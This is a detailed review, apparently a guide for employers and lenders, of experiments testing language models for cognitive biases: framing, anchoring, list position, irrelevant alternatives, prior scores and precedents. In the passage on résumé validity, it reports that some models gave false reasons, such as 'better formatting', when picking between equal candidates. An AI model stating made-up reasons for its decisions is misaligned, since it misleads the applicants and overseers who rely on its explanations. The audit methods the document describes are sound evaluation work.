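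Repetition can also reveal effects that cancel across applicants. Suppose the lender runs each version of each file 20 times. The model approves one file 4 times without the sentence and 16 times with it, and does the reverse with another. Each gap of 12 in 20 is nearly four times its standard error, so neither is likely to be noise, although together they produce no net shift. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because some would arise by chance among a thousand files. The lender can estimate how many by running the unchanged files in two batches and comparing the results.

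Many researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero so that the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Malberg and colleagues did this, and so does *CogBias* (2026), a later benchmark that also pairs each case with and without a trigger. This setting makes results easier to reproduce, but adding words of any kind can still change a borderline decision, and repeating the prompt won't reveal this.

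At any temperature, the lender could also run a second control version with a sentence of similar length that has no plausible bearing on the decision, such as "The previous application arrived on a Tuesday." If that sentence changes as many decisions as the one about the earlier approval, and in the same direction, the information about the approval isn't causing the changes. The test should also use the same temperature and other settings as the system that makes the real decisions.

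### Tests on college admissions

Echterhoff and colleagues published their tests as BiasBuster. In each of the 13,465 prompts, a model assesses applicants to a college programme or a research laboratory. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They also tested ways to correct the biases, including having the model rewrite its own prompt.

The framing test changes one word of the question, asking the model whether it would "admit" or "reject" a student. The model first reads the student's profile and is told that the programme typically admits 30% of students. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students with the "admit" wording and 78.0% with the "reject" wording. GPT-3.5's admission rate fell from 68.5% to 52.0%.

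To save money, the researchers gave the GPT models only 400 prompts per experiment, which would be 200 students under each wording. Even with so few prompts, the result for GPT-4 is far too large to be chance. The net change is 81 students. Given the two rates, at most 125 students could have changed in one direction and 44 in the other, and even then McNemar's statistic would be 81²/169, or about 39.

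An auditor should look at the admission rates as well as the gap between them, because a model that rejects nearly everyone will have a small gap even if it is prone to framing effects. The smaller Llama 2 admitted 0.2% of students under one wording and none under the other, so its gap of 0.2 percentage points is little evidence that it resists framing.

For anchoring on past decisions, the researchers measured how firmly the model stuck to its view of each student when the order changed. Their formula, a normalised distance between two pairs of probabilities, simplifies to

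distance for student i = |rᵢ − r|

where rᵢ is the share of orders in which the model admitted student i, and r is its admission rate over all students. If the model admits 40% of students overall and one student in every order, that student's distance is 0.6. If it admits the student in 40% of the orders, the distance is zero, and the order may be deciding the outcome. The average distance was 0.362 for GPT-3.5, 0.250 for GPT-4, 0.200 for the larger Llama 2 and 0.079 for the smaller one.

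These averages are hard to compare because the highest possible value depends on the admission rate. A model that admits the same 30% of students in every order gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one that admits the same 5% gets only 0.095. A low average can therefore come from inconsistent decisions or from a model that gives almost every student the same decision. Separating the effect of order from noise would also require running each order several times.

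The status quo test mentions a past internship with one of four students, here the one listed as option A. The right baseline is how often a model chooses A when the prompt mentions no internship. Each student appears equally often in each position, so a model with no position bias would choose A 25% of the time. But the models favoured the first two options even without the internship, so comparing the share of A with 25% would confuse this position effect with status quo bias. Against the right baseline, every model except GPT-4 chose the former intern less often. Malberg and colleagues also found that status quo bias was, on average, the reverse of the human bias, with the managers in their tests preferring change.

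### Tests without a control version

Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases. They filled in each scenario with 25 different sets of specifics and phrased every resulting case at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. In total, 45 models produced more than 2.8 million answers. Software inferred each model's choice from its free text by looking for the option it mentioned and the positive or negative words nearby.

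The researchers decided in advance which answers to each question count as biased. In one example, the model interviews a highly qualified candidate who seems irritable and disengaged. Asking whether something is wrong counts as unbiased, and concluding that the candidate is a poor fit counts as biased. A model's score is the share of its answers that are biased. Scores ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model.

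Without a control version, there is no way to tell from these figures what the model would have answered without the feature meant to mislead it. Random guesses can also count as biased. In one scenario, people start laughing as someone enters the room, with no stated reason, and the model has to call this good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model choosing at random would get a rate of 67%. Weak models may have high rates partly because they answer badly in general. But irrelevant answers don't count as biased, so a model that fails to address the question looks better than it should.

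The comparison between levels of detail is more reliable, because the scenario stays the same. Adding basic context and a clear instruction reduced the share of biased answers from 28% to 18% for availability, the habit of judging events likely because examples come easily to mind. The same change raised the share from 33% to about 42% for overattribution, the bias in the interview example. An employer that tests a short prompt and then uses a long one can't assume the result still holds.

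### Results for newer models

Kraishan's October 2026 experiment tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though stronger models have come out since. It used 30 of the cases by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each model answered each version of a case ten times at a temperature of 1. The score is the difference between the average answers to the versions, as a share of the answer scale.

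Because the experiment tested six biases at once, Kraishan applied the Holm correction to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no bias. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Framing had the smallest p-value, about 0.0016, which becomes 0.010 when multiplied by six. Anchoring had the next smallest, about 0.0074, which becomes 0.037 when multiplied by five. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, had a p-value of about 0.049. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but multiplying it by four gives 0.197. The other three biases were further from the threshold.

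Anchoring appeared in all seven models and moved answers by an average of 16% of the scale. Longer reasoning before answering did not reliably weaken it, and reasoning models were not reliably less biased overall than their non-reasoning counterparts.

On the framing test, the models' answers shifted by 34% of the scale in the opposite direction to people's, and three other biases were also reversed in every model. Malberg and colleagues had found an average framing score of 0.41 in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the bias in newer models, and notes that the two experiments also sampled answers differently.

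The reversal may have a simpler explanation in the scoring formula. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, and both multiply the result by k. Suppose a model rates a project 6 out of 7 when the prompt reports its success rate and 4 when it reports its failure rate, as a person might. With k = 1, the original formula gives a positive score and Kraishan's gives −0.33. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's direction settings as specified. If that means k stayed the same, ordinary human-like framing would look reversed. A move up towards a high anchor would be positive under both formulas, which would fit the finding that only anchoring kept its usual sign. Checking the published code would settle the question, and until then the reversal is weak evidence. The absolute size of the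 shifts doesn't depend on the sign.

Evidence on single biases is also mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews several recent experiments. In one, GPT-5 wrongly rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. One group found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, while another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor number.

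### Whether the tests measure what they should

Critics have questioned whether such tests reveal anything about real decisions, partly because a model may recognise a puzzle and repeat the published answer. Textbooks and websites have reprinted the classic experiments for decades. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs (2025)* tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Bias puzzles are different material, but there is little reason to think that models have memorised them less well. Memorisation could make a model look more biased or less, since a textbook usually prints both the typical human mistake and the correct answer.

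Echterhoff and colleagues wrote new admissions prompts for this reason. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that rewritten questions may no longer measure what the originals did, and that researchers rarely check. Rewriting also may not hide the structure of a test. A question about whether to spend more than 87% is recognisable as an anchoring experiment whatever the product. New material may also enter training data once it is published, and the cases that Kraishan used had been public since 2024. An employer or lender can do better with its own past applications, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data if it keeps them private.

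Using real files also answers much of the objection that the scenarios are too generic. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists narrow sampling among the main threats to psychological research on models. The marketing manager in the anchoring test knows nothing about the company's finances or the cost of advertising, so almost any budget is defensible and there is little information to outweigh the anchor. A loan file contains income, debts and a payment history. The generic test can't show whether these details would make the anchor irrelevant in practice or whether it might still change borderline decisions. Malberg and colleagues warn that no benchmark removes the need to test a model for its specific use. But a benchmark can suggest which biases to look for and supply a design that the lender can fill with its own files, prompt and decision format.

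The hardest objection is that a test may apply the wrong standard of rationality. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers on language models often confuse cognitive effects with biases and overlook that the effects may be useful. Some published tests support this argument. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the model meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and has to say which is the therapist. Choosing the person in dress trousers counts as biased, on the grounds that each person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence that a sensible person would use.

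The test for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, has a mathematical problem. Malberg and colleagues offer the model a certain gain of a, or a gamble with equal chances of winning λa and losing a, where λ is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as better on average. Its average value is

½ × λa − ½ × a = (λ − 1)a/2

which exceeds a only when λ is greater than 3. With a = $100 and λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth $75 on average, and a model that takes the certain $100 isn't showing any bias.

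Some tests avoid these disputes because they have a clear standard. Knipper and colleagues' framing example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so choosing the second is a mistake. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) states the unbiased answer for each of its nine biases in advance, which at least lets readers challenge those answers. A paired test needs only the weaker standard that the same relevant facts should lead to the same decision.

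Even this standard fails if the added feature carries information. A model might reasonably treat "more than 87%?" as evidence that such budgets are normal. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* handles this by presenting the same number in two ways, as the output of a random generator and as a figure from a reliable source. A model should respond to the reliable figure and ignore the random one. Tests should also include anchors from both ends of the scale, because models may not respond to them equally. Owusu and Feldman, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that high anchors moved Llama and Qwen models more than low ones did.

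## Comparing candidates: list order and irrelevant alternatives

An employer can have a model score each applicant alone or choose among several at once. When the model chooses among several, two more irrelevant factors can affect its decision. The order of the list can change which candidate it picks, and adding a third candidate can change which of two others it prefers.

### Measuring a position effect

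Suppose a model has to choose between Ana and Ben, and the auditor runs the comparison 100 times with each candidate listed first. Ana wins 90 times when listed first and 60 times when listed second, so the position effect on her chances is 30 percentage points. Her average over both orders, 75%, is the better measure of how strongly the model favors her. An auditor who tested only one order could not separate that preference from the effect of position. Many studies report how often the first-listed candidate wins, which here is 130 times out of 200 (90 for Ana and 40 for Ben), or 65%.

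A list of four candidates has 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and across all 24, each candidate is in each place six times. The auditor could save money with four rotated lists (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which also put everyone in each place equally often. But B comes directly after A in three of those four lists, so if a candidate looks worse right after a strong one, the rotation would mix that effect with the effect of position. In the full set, each candidate directly follows every other candidate equally often. Ten candidates have more than 3.6 million orders, so for long lists the auditor has to sample orders at random.

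### The same résumés in six formats

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used all 24 orders in a larger résumé-screening experiment. They started with 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in IT, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The researchers then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones, in every combination. For example, a backend engineer's résumé might lose SQL, a database query language, or gain Docker, a tool for packaging software. This produced 15 résumés per job, 210 in all, with a known order of merit among the résumés for each job.

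Fifteen people with experience in these fields compared baseline résumés with versions that differed by one qualification. They agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgments, so "stronger" is a reasonable label for most pairs. However, a model that rates two of these résumés about equally may match some of the human judgments.

Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés with ties allowed, and a ranking of four résumés.

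When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one far more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues report a gain of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. The researchers conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but this doesn't follow if the models declared many ties. For example, a model could pick the stronger résumé 45% of the time, pick the weaker one 25% of the time and call the other 30% ties.

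The lists of four showed the same tendency. The strongest résumé was still the most likely to win overall, but its chances were best when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top.

In the formats where models judged one résumé at a time, the main problem was insensitivity to missing qualifications. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgment fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

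| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the backend engineer, scores revealed differences that shortlisting decisions did not. MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. Yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time. Roy and colleagues also looked for the score that best separated each model's shortlisted résumés from its rejected ones. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, below even the weakest version's 59.5, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that set a pass mark of 60 and later switched models would therefore change its hiring standard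 unintentionally.

Even on a finer scale, models can weight qualifications poorly. For the same job, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points for missing SQL and 4 for missing automated testing, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated score rose by 2 when the testing experience was removed. With the checklist, all the models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing required ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

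Roy and colleagues also varied the names. They found no significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. In a parallel test with names linked to five racial and ethnic groups, Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models had none.

### Models that favour the first candidate

Most earlier evidence points the other way. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two closely matched CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Across 30,690 decisions, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Every model favoured the first candidate except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which favoured the second. The models chose candidates with female names 56.9% of the time, so position had about twice as large an effect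 as gender.

The age of the models Rozado tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, does not explain the disagreement, because Vohra and Ravikiran found a small gain for the first-listed candidate using current models and lists of four. They tested none of the four models that Roy and colleagues used, and also used different résumés and prompts, so it is unclear which difference reversed the direction of the effect. Experiments that change fewer things at a time show that some of these differences can reverse it.

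Changing the model alone can change which list position is favoured. On five-option multiple-choice questions in *SCOPE* (2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models leaned towards the first option, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the fourth or last.

The position a model favours also depends on the quality of the candidates. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, sorted invented résumés into four tiers and had three small models choose between candidates from the same tier. The models favoured the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak, though the tier at which the preference switched varied by model. With three weak candidates, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku tended to favour the middle one. The pattern was similar, and often clearer, when the models chose paint colours for a child's room. This pattern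 can't fully explain Roy and colleagues' results, because their models favoured the last position even when the lists contained résumés with extra qualifications.

The format of the answer may matter too, though there is less evidence for this. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied the order of possible answers in three formats and found little effect in most models. The exception was GPT-5 mini, for which the effect reached 23.3 percentage points when it had to answer yes or no.

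List length mainly affects how strongly order biases the choice. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models questions with one correct option among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160. The tasks included medical diagnosis and finding the right document, but not hiring. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the top.

To see how this happens, the researchers first found the wrong option that a model rated highest, then inserted the correct one at different points in the list. The later they inserted it, the more often the model still chose the wrong option. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant material, with the number of options unchanged, altered average accuracy by no more than about 6.5 percentage points in either direction, so extra text was not the main cause. Attention did not predict the choices either. With 80 options,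 Phi-4-mini's attention was greater on later entries and Llama-3.1-8B's was spread fairly evenly, but both models chose mostly from the top. The theory that links position to attention is therefore a poor guide to which applicant will benefit.

An employer can't rely on results from a different model, or even from the same model tested with shorter lists or a different answer format. It has to test the system as configured, with its own prompt and lists of the length it uses, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

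### Ties and changed preferences

A position effect does more harm when it leads a model to reject the better candidate than when it only settles ties. The two cases can look identical, because a model that always picks the first of two candidates may have no preference between them or a preference too weak to overcome the advantage of being listed first.

Yin and colleagues separate the two cases by raising the temperature above zero and repeating the question. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5.0 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 for whoever is listed first. At a temperature of zero, the first candidate always wins. If a higher temperature adds a uniformly random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. B's average of 62.5% is above half, which reveals the model's preference for B.

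When they did this with real models, eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour tier showed a significant preference, although position had determined almost every choice at a temperature of zero. In one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other, a preference that list order had hidden when the temperature was fixed at zero.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a milder explanation, which is that a model with no preference picks by position when it has to choose. If a model picks whichever candidate is labelled A in both orders, averaging its answers gives 50–50, and the researchers found that treating such cases as ties improved their predictions of the model's other choices. They also found that order effects became rarer in larger models. Indifference probably explains many order effects between closely matched candidates. It doesn't explain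 the results of Roy and colleagues, whose models could declare a tie and had a stronger résumé to choose.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests more directly whether models can tell better candidates from equal ones. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 real job descriptions and built résumés by the method that Roy and colleagues later adapted, adding or removing one, two or three qualifications. Nine models compared pairs of résumés and could abstain. The right answer was to choose the better candidate in unequal pairs and to abstain in equal pairs, which differed only in wording and in signals of race and sex.

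The table shows six of the nine models. It gives ranges because two different models wrote the résumés, and the last column covers only software engineers.

| Model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three apart | Errors that were wrong picks, not abstentions | Abstained on equal candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% | 95% |
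| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems excellent at recognising equal candidates, but it also abstained on about half of the unequal pairs that were one qualification apart. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose someone, even when the candidates were equal. The best models handled both kinds of pair well, and when they failed on unequal pairs, they usually declined to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 96% of unequal pairs, and only 7% of its errors were wrong picks, so it preferred the worse candidate in roughly three of every 1,000 unequal pairs.

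On real résumés, anonymised and taken from Reddit, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and abstained more often. When they chose between equal candidates, some of the reasons they gave were false, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

These results look far better than those of Roy and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, which keeps position from distorting the average but also hides its effect. A model that picks the better résumé 98% of the time when it comes second and 82% of the time when it comes first would score 90%. The figures from Castleman and colleagues also depend on letting the model abstain. Many employers don't allow this because they need a shortlist of fixed length, and when two candidates are equal, little except position,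 names and chance can determine a forced choice.

### Adding a third candidate

If a model prefers candidate A to candidate B, adding candidate C shouldn't make it prefer B to A. Decision theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. C can still win, and can take choices from both A and B, as long as the model chooses A and B in the same proportion as before.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and candidate B had 6 and 3. The prompt said that both skills were equally important, so there was no clear winner. Candidate C had 2 and 5. C is worse than A in both skills, so nobody should hire C while A is available, but C is better than B in patient care. There is an attraction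 effect if A's chances rise when C joins the list.

An invented example shows how this differs from other ways in which C could affect the choice:

| | A chosen | B chosen | C chosen | A's share divided by B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before C joins | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 |
| C takes equally from both | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Attraction effect | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.6 |
| C takes only from A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.8 |

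The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six jobs, with and without C. They used all six orders of the three candidates to keep position from affecting the result. For GPT-4, they collected 100 answers in each order, or 600 per case. For GPT-3.5, they could read the probability of each choice directly from the model.

A's chances rose for all six jobs in GPT-3.5 and for five of the six in GPT-4, where the effect was larger on average. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared only after the researchers gave C the same degree as A. In GPT-3.5, the strength of the effect also changed with C's gender, which was indicated only by the words "his" and "her". A warning in the prompt about such decoys did not remove the effect.

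A decoy can appear by accident, for example when an applicant's old CV is still in the database beside the new one. An applicant could also exploit the effect by applying again under another name with slightly worse qualifications.

Both models are long out of date, and most newer evidence comes from outside hiring. In Yin and colleagues' colour test, GPT-4o mini preferred pale coral to emerald green in either order. When beige was added and emerald green was listed first, the model consistently chose emerald green. This switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it depended on the order, so it may be partly a position effect.

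*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a more recent commercial system, Jev, on classifying short texts. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and compared the shifts caused by adding options with the variation between identical requests. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two, but in the opposite direction to the attraction effect. An option that resembled the wrong answer drew choices from it and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. Adding an unrelated option changed the top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a near-copy of an existing option changed it in 15%.

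A duplicate CV would lose an applicant votes if a hiring model behaved like Jev, but gain them votes if it behaved like GPT-4. The classification test can't show which is more likely, because an intermediate label may be a sensible answer for a text, whereas candidate C is never a sensible choice. An auditor can find out by adding a clearly worse copy of one finalist, then a clearly worse copy of the other, and checking each time whether the split between the finalists changes. The auditor has to test each version of the list in every order, because adding a candidate can also change the finalists' positions.

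### The order of facts within an application

Scoring applicants one at a time removes the list and the rival candidates, but each application still presents its facts in some order. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people formed a better impression of someone when a description listed the favourable adjectives before the unfavourable ones.

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 200 pairs described two candidates with the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative. One description listed the positive adjectives first, and the other listed the negative ones first.

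When asked to choose one of the two for an interview, GPT-4o behaved much like Asch's participants. In 65.5% of pairs it picked the candidate whose positive adjectives were listed first, and in 31% it picked the other. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude refused every time, on the grounds that the candidates were the same.

Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5, and the pattern reversed:

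| Model | Higher rating with positive adjectives first | Higher rating with negative adjectives first | Same rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

These differences are too large to be chance. Claude's ratings favoured the negative-first description in 35 pairs and the positive-first one in 10, which gives a McNemar statistic of 25²/45, or about 14. GPT-4o's is about 11 and Gemini's is far higher. Claude recognised the candidates as identical and refused to choose between them when they were shown together, but that was no evidence that it would treat them identically when they were shown separately.

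The effect may also have affected other experiments. In Valkanova and Yordanov's test, candidates A and B should have been evenly matched, but for some jobs one was a clear favourite before C was added. The researchers suggest that the order in which they listed each candidate's two skills may be one reason.

Six adjectives give a model little to base a rating on, and the models in this experiment are old. The dates, employers and qualifications in a résumé could easily matter more than the order of its sections. An employer can check whether order affects the score by moving the education section above the work history, or a career gap from the first page to the last, and having the model score both versions several times.

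## The influence of earlier numbers, past decisions and feedback

The prompt for a hiring or lending decision often contains more than the application, such as a score from an earlier stage, the decisions on similar applications, or a record of how previous hires turned out. Any of these can change the model's decision even when the application stays the same.

### Scores from an earlier stage

Suppose an employer's software scores every résumé, and a second model writes a recommendation for those that pass. If the software copies the applicant's whole record into the second prompt, that prompt will include the first score. If an applicant revises and resubmits an application, the record may also include a line such as "Attempt 2, prior score 2.7". Roy and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no screen gives the model complete authority over the shortlist, while a checklist leaves the final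 decision to a person. But detailed results can also anchor the decision of a second judge, human or machine, who receives them.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how mentioning an earlier score affects models that grade text. Eight models graded 20 answers of moderate to good quality, on tasks such as summarising and creative writing, from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. Another also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the answer's quality. Each model graded each answer 100 times in each version, at each of four temperatures.

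The table shows how the extra lines changed the results. Cohen's d is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
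| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The average score fell reliably in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. All eight models are more than a year old, and none of the texts was a job or loan application.

It is less clear that the number itself caused the fall. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so each one also implied that an earlier judge had rejected the answer. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade dropped from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the model had been anchoring on the number, 3.9 should have lowered the grade less. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, as anchoring would predict. An auditor can separate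 the two explanations by adding prior scores above the pass mark and by putting an irrelevant number, such as a file reference, in the same place.

The effect also appeared in a second review of real decisions. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-sort 441 messages that an older model had sorted into three compliance categories. Human reviewers had already established the right answers, and the older model had been wrong about 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when the prompt left out the old label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. On the other 219, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers attached a wrong label. A lender that shows the first decision to its second reviewer may therefore catch fewer of the first reviewer's mistakes.

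Other experiments use anchors that do not imply a rejection. Kraishan put a number in a preliminary question. The average shift towards it ranged from 11% of the answer scale in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 20% in Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Replacing a 10 with a 65 raised their estimates by a median of 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and the models are too old and small for their results to be a good guide to current ones.

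Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions with a high or low hint. All but 11 of the 162 differences between the answers were in the direction of the hints. But some hints contained relevant information, such as another player's forecast of the temperature in Ottawa or last week's highest and lowest share prices.

The design of the test matters too. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different questions, anchors, system prompts, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers to create 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, in order to demonstrate how such choices can lead to different conclusions. The model's confidence also seems to matter. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman report experiments showing that models can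 resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that unsure models remain susceptible even when they are right.

### Runs of earlier verdicts

Some systems judge many items in one conversation to save money, so the model's earlier verdicts remain in its context. Echterhoff and colleagues shuffled the order of such decisions in their admissions test. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the mix of earlier verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items alone and after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were either mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

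The earlier verdicts moved the next one by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was uncertain when it judged them alone (a Cohen's d of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for the rest). Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and a run of "no" verdicts had about 1.5 times the effect of a run of "yes" verdicts.

Two problems weaken this evidence. About 7% of the answers were neither a clear yes nor a clear no, and the effect almost disappears under the worst-case assumption about them. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because Temkit describes a shift towards the earlier verdicts, but the average score is negative, which means a shift away from them under the paper's formula.

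*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided three clear-cut refund, warranty or insurance cases and then a borderline one. It approved the borderline case 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, although the interval includes zero. A run of approvals could therefore help or hurt the next applicant, and an employer or lender that batches applications would have to test its own system to find out.

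### Separating the facts of a precedent from its decision

The main experiments by Yao and colleagues concern precedents, past cases that a system looks up and adds to the prompt because they resemble the new one. Each precedent contains the facts of the case and the recorded decision. Strong cases tend to be approved, so a lender that only compared approved precedents with denied ones couldn't tell whether the facts or the decision influenced the model.

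To separate them, one of the researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief, and wrote 310 requests. DeepSeek decided each request four times, and the 65 that it both approved and denied at least once became the borderline cases. Each of these had six near-copies with a few details changed so that the rules called for approval in three and denial in three. The model saw one set of three at a time, with the recorded decisions all given as "approve", all given as "deny", or left out. The new request and the rules stayed the same, and the prompt told the model to decide by applying the rules to the facts.

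One case concerns a refund request to Steam, an online games shop. Steam's policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than 2 hours, and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The customer bought the game 9 days ago and has played it for 3 hours, but an update has removed the online mode that the shop page advertised. When shown no precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six tries.

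The first set of precedents contained the same complaint, but the rules counted against a refund in each case. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, another had a ban on the game, and the third had owned the game for 200 days and played for 120 hours. When the precedents were marked "deny" or showed no decision, DeepSeek refused the new request in all six tries. When they were marked "approve", it granted the request in all six, and one answer cited "similar past cases" as grounds for a discretionary refund.

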